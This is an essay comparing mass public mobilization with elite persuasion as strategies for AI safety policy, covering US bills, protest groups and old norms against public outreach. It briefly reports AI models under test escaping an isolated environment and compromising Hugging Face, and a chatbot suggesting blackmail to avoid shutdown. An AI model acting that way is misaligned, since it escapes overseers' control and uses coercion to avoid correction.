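# Mass public mobilization versus elite persuasion as AI safety strategy

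## What do the two strategies try to change, and how?

Mass mobilization and elite persuasion both try to get governments and companies to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Elite persuasion targets the few people who make or advise on decisions, such as lawmakers, officials, executives and experts, and tries to change what they believe about the danger. Mass mobilization organises large numbers of ordinary people to press those decision-makers through votes, letters, protests, petitions or boycotts. It mainly changes decision-makers' incentives, so a politician who doubts the danger may still decide that ignoring it is politically riskier than acting. Campaigners who choose between the two are in effect judging whether decision-makers lack information or a motive to act.

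Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier AI, the most capable systems available, and some of them are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists the catastrophes that many experts fear, which are human extinction from a misaligned superintelligence (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend), geopolitical instability, and misuse by malicious actors, for instance to build biological weapons. Developers train these systems on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and they cannot reliably check what goals a system has acquired. Legal drafters use a much lower threshold for catastrophe than extinction. A discussion draft from Anthropic, quoted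 in the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The breach is good evidence that current systems can act outside the limits their developers set, but whether far more capable ones would threaten humanity remains in dispute.

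### Four steps from a warning to a lasting policy

In a simplified model, a safety policy requires decision-makers to hear of the risk, believe it, find it worth acting on, and keep the policy afterwards. Legislators vote for many bills they have never thought about, but these four steps make it easier to see what advocates say each strategy contributes.

| Step | Elite persuasion | Mass mobilization |
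|---|---|---|
| Hear of the risk | Briefings, expert reports, advisers inside government | Calls, visits, protests and the news coverage they attract |
| Believe it | Evidence, and answers to objections, from people whom decision-makers trust | Little directly, though worried voters make the claim more respectable |
| Find it worth acting on | Appeals to duty, national interest and fear of later blame | Votes to win, and organised opposition to avoid |
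| Keep the policy | Officials and agencies that understand its purpose | Voters who would notice a repeal and punish it |

### One legislator and one bill

A hypothetical member of the US House of Representatives must decide at the end of 2026 whether to back the FRONTIER Act, a real bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the bill would require AI developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model's development or use on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

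On the elite route, a scientist or a former AI company employee meets the member for half an hour and explains what could go wrong. Her staff raise objections and the visitor answers them. A colleague then invites her to join the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a cross-party group. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caucus already had more than two dozen House members. The route can fail early, if she never takes the meeting or if a company's lobbyist sounds just as expert the following week. It can also fail after she is convinced, because the briefing gives her no way to counter the industry's campaign spending. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Leading the Future, a network of political spending committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's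 agenda and oppose those who do not.

A member of Congress who is fully convinced of the risk from AI could still reasonably decide to spend her effort on something that can pass. The Cato Institute points out that any AI law from the new Congress must survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at a minimum of 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

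Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, sponsored a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed". *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill had the unanimous support of a House committee but died in the Senate. Persuasion had evidently worked on some legislators, while the others faced opposition from an administration of their own party. In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, so defying the White House did not end his career. But many things affect primaries, and the result is poor evidence that voters rewarded the bill.

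In the mass mobilization strategy, the House member hears about the risk from constituents who phone, write, and turn up at town halls. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites surveys of congressional staff in which over 90 percent said that a visit or a personalised email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member, though what staff say in surveys is weaker evidence than how members vote. An organised group can then threaten consequences. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported that in October 2026 a group called Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. Under that kind of pressure, the member might back the FRONTIER Act even if she believes none of the claims about superintelligence.

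Mass mobilization can fail to improve safety if legislators feel only a general demand to do something about AI, because almost any AI bill will relieve that pressure. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a good deal of AI policy would satisfy people who want regulation while doing little for safety.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill, illustrates how easily a law can leave gaps. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. That breach was a warning shot, an incident alarming enough to draw wide attention without being an irreversible catastrophe, and it probably did more to put the subject before Congress that week than either strategy could have. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of powerful AI systems, but it covers only systems that companies offer to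 others and incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The law would apparently not have covered it. A specialist adviser might spot that gap, but few constituents would.

### Opinion, salience and constituency

How much pressure the member feels depends on her voters' opinions, the salience of the issue, and whether there is a constituency for it. Opinion is the answer people give pollsters. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with others. A constituency is a group of voters, visible to politicians, who care enough about the issue to reward or punish politicians over it.

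According to 80,000 Hours, large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue is not yet extremely important to them. Legislators can go against such a majority at little risk, because hardly anyone will change their vote over it. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls policymaking on issues that matter little to voters "quiet politics", and organised business usually wins there.

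AI became a more prominent issue with the midterm elections of November 2026. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This figure doesn't distinguish voters angry about a construction site from voters afraid of extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which is clearer evidence of what they wanted. Visible organisation around catastrophic risk itself looks much smaller. A London march for a pause (a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems, which campaigners usually propose as an international agreement) drew hundreds of people, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, a petition to the US Senate, had 645 signatures.

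Leicht argues that policymakers respond to a small movement because they read it as a sign of a much larger public mood, not because they want its few thousand votes. A few hundred callers may therefore sway a legislator who thinks they are typical constituents. They will hardly sway her if she suspects astroturfing, in which an organised interest creates or pays for a campaign and presents it as a spontaneous public one.

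### Between the poles

Most actual campaigns mix the two strategies. Safety researchers who take jobs in government institutes or AI companies and argue their case internally are close to pure elite persuasion. ControlAI, a campaign group, is nearer the middle. Its staff brief British parliamentarians one at a time, and its *The Direct Institutional Plan* also targets officials, the media and civil society. In a discussion under the forum post *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the group describes its plan as informing both the public and lawmakers at scale. It also asks each lawmaker to take a public position, which others can then hold them to. Constituents who visit their representatives are closer to mass mobilization, followed by groups that threaten to oppose candidates, and then by marchers and hunger strikers at the far end.

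Political spending does not fit well into either strategy. Leading the Future changes politicians' incentives without organising a crowd. An advertisement that only explains the risk changes public beliefs but puts no pressure on anyone until people act on those beliefs.

Each strategy also helps the other. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it. The woman who started the Resistbot petition for the bill wrote that she had been horrified to read warnings from researchers at Anthropic. Those warnings were an elite cue for her, which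 is a signal from a trusted leader, party or expert that people use as a shortcut to form an opinion. She then used the petition to press senators to support the bill.

A campaign that uses both strategies may need more than one message. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits ControlAI's three-person team with persuading over a hundred parliamentarians from different parties by talking about extinction, but calls extinction the wrong frame for getting the public to organise, vote and write letters.

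### The case for each side

The forum post *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* leans towards persuading experts and policymakers. A narrow audience makes it easier to keep the subject out of party politics. Once voters divide into camps for and against safety, advocates will struggle to work with one of the parties, and the other party's ideology will shape the policy. Honest discussion is also easier with a few people than with a crowd. Most people pay attention to what affects their daily lives, so they may not start to care until the harm is concrete, which could be too late. Lobbying is quicker than changing public opinion, which matters a great deal if AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability) are short.

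The post answers the objection that governments need an incentive by arguing that officials dealt with biological weapons and asteroid impacts without popular demand, and that export controls on AI technology owed little to voters. The first two examples seem weak because a binding law on frontier AI, unlike asteroid tracking, threatens a rich industry. Export controls are a closer comparison, but they also show how easily policy can weaken when voters are not watching. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The post also concedes that AI has already become politicised and that climate activism built a popular movement around a mainly future risk.

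Leicht also worries that movements are hard to control. Useful safety policy changes as the technology does, but a movement commits to fixed demands and struggles to revise them. He also expects movement drift, a gradual shift from the founders' goal to goals that members or allies care about more.

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause, has made the opposing case. She argues that insiders depend on the goodwill of companies and officials who have little reason to help them. Visible public support helps lawmakers resist industry lobbying, and a loud demand for a pause makes audits and reporting rules look moderate. She wants outside pressure to complement inside work, which she thinks safety advocates have favoured too heavily. She grants that politicisation is a real danger but expects it to happen anyway, and she thinks that if safety advocates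 stay silent, companies and politicians will define the issue for the public. In her view, a movement has to say what the law should achieve but can leave the drafting to legislatures, and "pause" is a short demand that is hard to misread.

Her colleague Felix de Simone told Transformer that a pause is already broadly popular and that the group's job is to turn that support into action. 80,000 Hours goes further and argues that the US government could stop a race to superintelligence with little difficulty if that were truly its top priority, because the work needs a few thousand experts and chips from a handful of factories. That argument depends almost entirely on the government making it the top priority. It also doesn't help the House member much, since the FRONTIER Act contains audits and emergency powers but no general pause. The member's callers might see a vote for the act as progress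 or as an evasion.

### Evidence that would favour either

If decision-makers mainly lack information, legislators who receive briefings should take difficult steps that comparable colleagues do not, such as sponsoring bills, giving up committee time, or voting against their party. Their policies should also survive a change of government without voters to defend them. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares the rate at which ControlAI recruits lawmakers with the record of other campaigns, taking account of staffing and each campaign's advantages at launch. A high rate would be encouraging, but signing takes little effort or political risk, so recruitment figures are evidence that lawmakers heard the message and perhaps believed it, but much weaker evidence that they will act on it.

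Believing that AI is dangerous can lead people to take the wrong action. An opponent of ControlAI's plan, commenting under *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, recalls that Elon Musk's early worry about the danger of AI led him to start OpenAI. This is a single case, but it counts against the expectation that informed elites will choose caution.

If decision-makers mainly lack a motive, organised pressure from constituents should shift legislators' positions even when their own view of the risk stays the same, and the shift should be largest where voters rank the issue highest. Mobilization would count as a safety strategy only if the resulting laws also addressed catastrophic risk. A series of data centre restrictions would show that voters can influence AI policy, but would be little evidence that campaigners can direct that influence towards preventing loss of control. Hardening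 party lines would also count against mobilization.

The two effects will be hard to separate, because the legislators most willing to take a briefing may be those whose voters already worry about AI. The most useful study would compare similar legislators facing the same vote, some who had heard only from experts and others who had heard only from their constituents.

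## Why did people worried about AI risk avoid the public for so long?

Before 2023, most people who worked on catastrophic AI risk expected public attention to do more harm than good. They were a small group with close ties to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that the group excluded the public "by design" and kept the discussion among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?*, a question-and-answer page, also describes the field as historically very cautious, "possibly too much so". Several of the dangers the group feared arrived anyway, often through elite channels or without outreach contributing, so staying quiet prevented less than they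 had hoped.

### Ideas that lose their detail

One of the clearest arguments for caution concerned effective altruism rather than AI. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017), written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, starts from the telephone game, in which a message gets garbled as players whisper it down a line. Effective altruism consists of many connected and heavily qualified ideas, and some channels strip the qualifications away. Vaughan judged a channel by how many ideas it could carry, in how much depth, how much feedback the speaker got, and whether the setting made people willing to change their minds. A heated political argument on Twitter fails all four tests, while a long private conversation does well.

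Vaughan's main example was earning to give, the idea of taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Its promoters had worked through the complications in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis. When they took a simple version to the mass media, the headlines included "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

A garbled message does lasting damage if the people who reject it are harder to win over later. Vaughan took this point from a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which separates awareness (how much people know about an idea) from inclination (how much they like it). Raising awareness alone may bring in recruits quickly but reduce the number of people who could ever join. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* makes the same point. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, by an experienced social media campaigner, describes Vaughan's model as widely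 cited among effective altruists.

The argument is strong for a movement that wants recruits who can apply its principles to new cases. It is much weaker for a campaign that wants voters to support a law, because a voter can usefully ask for independent audits without knowing how developers train a model. It also ignores the harm silence can do, which depends on who speaks instead. *Cause exploration prizes expanding communication about AGI* warned early on that if advocates waited until they had a list of good policies, enthusiasm for building AGI quickly might become the dominant story first. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

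Keeping quiet did not save the careful version of the argument for a later audience. In 2026 Transformer reported that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals had filled the gap this left. It also cited a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk (human extinction or a comparably irreversible catastrophe) ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

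### One careless speaker

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) made a more formal argument for restraint. When several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, someone will act more often than is good for the group, because only one of them has to overestimate the benefits.

Suppose that publishing a dramatic warning would do harm, and that 20 people could publish it. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. To reduce this risk, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people give weight to what the rest of the group thinks before acting alone.

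Outreach seemed to fit this model because bad publicity is hard to reverse. A clumsy campaign makes the cause look like something only cranks worry about, and later advocates may struggle to change that impression. A commenter under *Expanding the number of people aware of (and ideally, working on) the alignment problem is a high-leverage activity* called this danger "idea inoculation".

The 64 percent figure assumes that people don't learn from one another. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who treat the inaction of others as evidence suffer less from the curse. But if everyone reads everyone else's silence as a considered judgement, the whole group may stay silent without anyone having examined the question. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, described something close to this, a "quasi-taboo" on discussing whether to slow AI development.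 *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* says that the journal version of the paper, by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), concedes that the historical record does not support the principle of conformity. The curse also applies at least as well to building dangerous AI, since the developer most confident of its safety will go first, and a norm against public warnings did nothing to prevent that.

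Some advocates did speak carelessly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired John Sherman, who had spent decades in television and video production, to lead its public engagement. According to Transformer, it parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack.

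*In defence of attempting unnatural or extreme strategies* listed threats against AI researchers among the possible costs of alarming the public, and that fear now looks well founded. There is much less evidence that such episodes discredit the cause. Many people outside the field applauded the attack online, which is itself disturbing, and a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that summer.

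### Publicity and the race to build

*In defence of attempting unnatural or extreme strategies* also lists the worry that warning people about misaligned AI could lead them to try to build AGI sooner. Any such warning has to explain what AGI is, and the audience might remember only that part.

Whether a warning speeds up the race should depend on how much danger the listener takes from it, and a simple game in Grace's essay helps to show why. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs both players 10. If they survive, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. One player's expected payoffs are:

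| | Other player holds back | Other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If the other payoffs stay the same, building is always the better choice when the chance of catastrophe is below 45 percent, and holding back is always better when it is above 90 percent. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and real decision-makers will not calculate like this. Still, someone who learns only that AI could bring enormous power has a reason to race, while someone who also believes it might kill everyone may have a reason to stop, especially if rivals believe it too.

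One very good piece of evidence for the fear that warnings would spur AI development is that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the danger, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer. In *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, Landau-Taylor blames the field's advocacy for inspiring other leading labs as well, and expects governments to react similarly. On this view, if the US government came to see AI as the key to humanity's future, it would develop AI for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt.

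But Elon Musk and OpenAI's other founders heard about superintelligence without a mass campaign, and ordinary voters who hear about it cannot start a frontier AI company. OpenAI's founding is therefore at least as much a warning about persuading elites as about mobilizing the public.

### Colleagues and parties

Safety advocates also worried about alienating the AI researchers whose cooperation they needed. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, who predicted that regulation to slow research would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technological progress. He also expected that trying it would lead AI researchers to see safety advocates as enemies and "morons, weirdos, Luddites". The blogger Scott Alexander had similarly objected that agitating for slower progress meant "defecting" against friends in AI companies whose goodwill kept safety on the agenda there.

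Grace replied that AI researchers presumably do not want to destroy the world, and that the median researcher in surveys gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, so asking for caution was a way to cooperate with many of them. She also questioned who "we" meant in these discussions, since plenty of people outside the safety community could campaign even if the community had to protect its friendships.

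Byrnes turned out to be wrong about voters. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a worse net rating than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The record on researchers is mixed. AI company chiefs and leading academics signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023. But Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign to brief lawmakers, observes in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that they have been less explicit since.

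The field's insularity had not earned it much respect from other academics either. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

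The fear of partisanship is harder to test. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* blames polarisation mainly on people outside government who make money from anger, and notes that politicians cooperate on issues the public ignores, such as corn subsidies and copyright extensions. Both policies benefit organised producers, so they are poor arguments for settling AI policy quietly. Distrust of the field also grew without a popular campaign. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", a left-wing senator, while the left in Washington thinks "they are the devil". Transformer attributes the distrust partly to the field's secrecy.

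### The early case for speaking up

Grace published her essay in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Her main complaint was that people had spent well over a decade on the wildly ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious to think about. She listed valuable technologies that societies have slowed or avoided out of caution, including human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear energy and some genetic research. Countries with different cultures often adopted similar restrictions. Human cloning never had an industry like AI's behind it, but nuclear energy did, so restraint is possible despite large commercial interests.

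Grace's evidence about the public was anecdotal. She had discussed AI risk with Uber drivers, a makeup artist and her therapist, and had little trouble making herself understood. These conversations don't show that people would vote against a politician over the issue, but they do count against the belief that only an intellectual elite could follow the argument. Grace suspected that many people assumed someone had programmed modern AI systems by hand, and might share the worry once they learned otherwise. She had no strong view on whether to slow AI research, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that the question deserved more attention.

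A contributor to *The EA consensus is roughly that being blunt about AI risks in the broader public would cause social havoc* found that consensus "odd and patronising". The contributor suspected that the field was protecting its image, because it looked "pro-active" while the public knew nothing, and people who understood the danger would see how unprepared the field was.

Grace thought that temperament mattered as well as argument. Many people in the field love technology and hate to sound like Luddites. Trying to slow someone else's project feels hostile, and some of them heard "slow down AI" and thought of sabotage or terrorism before lobbying.

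### Do the old habits still get in the way?

In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One placard read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID". According to the article, such protests typically demand that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else does too. That condition makes sense in Grace's game, where a player who holds back while the other builds gets the worst result in the table. But the demand is hard to chant, and passers-by have to follow the reasoning before joining in.

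Protests depend on many people repeating a simple message, while users of forums like LessWrong reward whoever finds the flaw in it. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme for people making videos about AI safety, told Transformer that people in the field rarely do anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it will work. In the discussion under Alfour's essay, a critic said an earlier ControlAI campaign against deepfakes was misleading and cited cherry-picked statistics. Alfour answered that the page was "not written in LessWrong English" because it was part of a public campaign. The critic's standard helps keep a movement honest, but most campaign advertising would not meet it.

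The field also lacks many of the people most likely to join a movement. The Seismic survey found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety, particularly in technical roles. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that organisers start with the people a problem affects most because those people will fight hardest. He thinks AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with such groups.

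Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did as much as anyone to shape the culture of avoiding the public, but they have since turned to public outreach. They met Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest the following month.

### Did the field misjudge its bottleneck?

Alfour divides political work into getting attention, giving information, persuading people to care, and getting them to act. He argues that policy groups protected their respectability because they thought persuasion was the hard part. In his view, most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians could not be told about these things, but in little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign.

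Alfour says people worried about AI risk kept finding reasons to do something more comfortable. A worried investor can put money into Anthropic, an engineer can join a company's safety team, and a policy specialist can work for a think tank that rarely mentions extinction. A philanthropist can fund any of these. When Alfour raised money for ControlAI, potential donors repeatedly asked why they shouldn't support a less problematic project.

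A critic in the comments counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112, about 5 percent of the chamber. A parliamentary motion about chatbots had attracted 33. He looked up five of the 35 at random and found that one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. The statement also only urged the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful systems. Another commenter argued that information may be enough to get lawmakers to sign a vague statement, but that they must accept the worldview behind a law before they will pass one that costs companies a great deal of money.

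Alfour's figures are good evidence against the experts who said lawmakers would not listen. They are weak evidence that persuasion is easy, and even weaker evidence that research was a distraction. Lake's speech dwelt on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, so research that Alfour calls a diversion supplied some of its material. Alfour also argues more for speaking bluntly than for reaching a larger audience. ControlAI got its best results by speaking frankly to lawmakers in person, and someone could accept all of those results and still prefer elite persuasion to a mass movement.

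*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, another essay from 2026, sorts policymakers into four levels: those who know that serious people are worried, those who are convinced, those who actively push for safety, and those who champion it. A lawmaker who gives a signature may be only at the first level. The essay's author runs a think tank that does this kind of work and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason. The same caution applies to Alfour, who was raising money for the approach he recommends.

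### Hiring people who can organise

The AI safety field could pay people who are good at organising, since its own members dislike it. Singh's Frame Fellowship gives content creators eight weeks of support to bring AI safety to YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Sherman wants ordinary people to talk about the risk in their own communities, where they are not "strangers from a foreign land". His short stay at the Center for AI Safety suggests that an employer and a communicator also need to agree in advance on how far the rhetoric may go, and that this is harder than the hiring itself.

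Insisting on qualifying every slogan makes for awkward protests, but the same habit is useful in government, where it may help someone spot gaps in a bill, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. Leicht told Transformer that expert credibility is one of the field's strongest assets, and he fears that a badly run movement could ruin it. Separate organisations could let protesters and policy experts each do what they are good at, and spare research institutes from having to answer for what protesters say. That protection only works if outsiders can tell the organisations apart, and Transformer finds that the public's view of AI safety is already very hard to separate from its view of effective altruism.

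## What has changed in public concern and campaigning since ChatGPT?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost nobody was campaigning publicly to slow the AI race. By 2026, protest groups were active in more than fifteen countries, and safety donors were paying YouTube creators to explain how AI might kill everyone. Americans have also become more negative about AI, but there is much less evidence that they have become more afraid of extinction.

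### From open letters to organised groups

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed it, according to Morgan (2026), but the companies did not pause. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google to warn about the technology. Weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by AI company chiefs, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

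Both documents relied on the authority of their signatories and gave ordinary readers little to do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data to see whether the public responded. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the May statement but remained very low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose with news coverage of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide followed conversations with a chatbot. Search data is a rough measure, since people can support a law without looking it up, but it suggests that the 2023 warnings made people briefly curious without creating much demand for policy.

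Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as a Discord server. This history comes mainly from *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising appeal by da Rui and the group's chief executive, Maxime Fournes. A handful of people attended PauseAI's first protest in May 2023, and about 300 joined its London march in February 2026. What supporters do between marches matters more for a group that wants to build a constituency. PauseAI could not count this activity until it introduced Activoice, a tool for emailing a representative in under a minute. Its first coordinated campaign, timed for an AI summit in India, produced thousands of emails across fourteen countries.

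PauseAI puts its total spending since 2023 at under $600,000 and says it has more than fifteen national groups. About 200 people apply to volunteer each month. The French chapter has over a hundred paying members and its own staff. The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, so this mass-movement group also does elite persuasion. These are the group's own figures, and they don't cover PauseAI US, a separate organisation. If they are roughly right, PauseAI has built a lot for very little money, partly because people worked without pay, including Fournes, who did so full-time for two years. In mid-2026 the group warned that its money would run out in October and that it needed $300,000 a year to survive.

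Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI because they favoured civil disobedience, which PauseAI does not allow. Stop AI's members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Reichstadter later left the group after internal disputes, and in September 2025 he went on hunger strike for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters. Morgan found that the strike got press coverage but no response from the company. Stop AI's next leader moved away from talking only about extinction, because "when people get too scared they just kind of shut down".

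Older organisations changed course too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had concentrated on technical research for most of its history, made policy and communications its priority in 2024. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing for an international halt. A month later FLI released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. The condition of public support was a change from the 2023 letter, which had mainly asked laboratories to restrain themselves.

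FLI has since gathered a much odder coalition. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck, Bernie Sanders, labour unions and a conservative think tank all endorsed a declaration with priorities such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". These allies don't necessarily believe that AI could cause extinction. In Britain, Pull The Plug's *About Us* describes a grassroots group that wants binding citizens' assemblies on AI and says it isn't against the technology. A citizens' assembly could decide that advanced AI development should continue, so Pull The Plug could get what it wants without PauseAI getting a pause.

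The main groups differ in what they ask for and how they apply pressure. Their finances are hard to compare because the known figures cover different things.

| Group | Began | Demand | Main tactics | Supporters | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | 2014 | No superintelligence without scientific agreement on safety and strong public support | Open letters, coalitions, grants to creators | Public figures from left and right | Largely a 2021 gift from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin |
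| ControlAI | 2023 | A ban on superintelligence | Briefings for lawmakers, sponsored videos | 112 British parliamentarians backed its campaign | Has sought $50 million a year |
| PauseAI | 2023 | A pause under a binding treaty | Legal protests, emails to politicians, local groups | National groups in more than 15 countries | Under $600,000 since 2023, from donations and grants |
| Stop AI | 2024 | A permanent ban on AGI and superintelligence | Blockades and other civil disobedience | A small circle of activists | Unknown |
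| Pull The Plug | By early 2026 | Binding citizens' assemblies | Demonstrations, university campaigns, social media | Paying members | Memberships, foundations and individual gifts |

### Paying for an audience

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Some safety funding now goes to video makers. FLI started a digital media programme in 2025, has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Six months at that rate would match everything PauseAI says it has spent since 2023. FLI's spending on the programme is still small compared with the money that went to think tanks, laboratories and universities, so donors have added a public strategy without giving up the elite one.

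ControlAI's viewing figures show why campaigners pay creators. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration reached 1.6 million and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored reached 1.8 million. Together, those two videos had more than 400 times the views of the whole channel. ControlAI was paying for audiences that other people had spent years building, but we can't tell whether the views were cheap without the price of each deal.

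View counts are also a poor measure of persuasion. Hank Green, the YouTuber behind *SciShow*, said that he takes the warnings seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". If the campaign did not persuade him, it may not have persuaded many of his viewers. A better measure would be whether viewers later wrote to politicians at a higher rate than similar people who never saw the video.

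Creators can reach people the AI safety field has struggled to reach. Janet Oganah, a Frame Fellowship participant, posts mainly about AI and work to a TikTok audience that is about 70 percent women. The fellowship required only that 60 percent of a participant's output deal with AI's effects on society, so videos about automation and videos about extinction both counted equally.

The desire for a large audience can tempt people to sensationalize AI risk. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

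Former White House AI adviser David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. Paid campaigns may have added to those feelings, but they came too late to have started them.

### Unease about AI in general

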